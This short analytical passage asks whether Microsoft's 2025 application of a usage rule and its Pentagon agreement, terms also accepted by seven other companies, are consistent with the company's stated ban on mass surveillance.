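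In 2025 Microsoft applied a rule it already claimed to have, for reasons that would have justified the same action in 2022, so the decision was neither erosion nor revision. The Pentagon agreement is harder to classify. Seven other companies accepted similar terms, which suggests that the Pentagon's demand was a common cause, and nothing public suggests that Microsoft's earlier work for Israel made it more willing to sign. Microsoft does not seem to have explained how its ban on mass surveillance applies to the agreement. The two decisions are consistent unless the contract drops the ban, in which case whether Microsoft applies the principle now depends on the customer.
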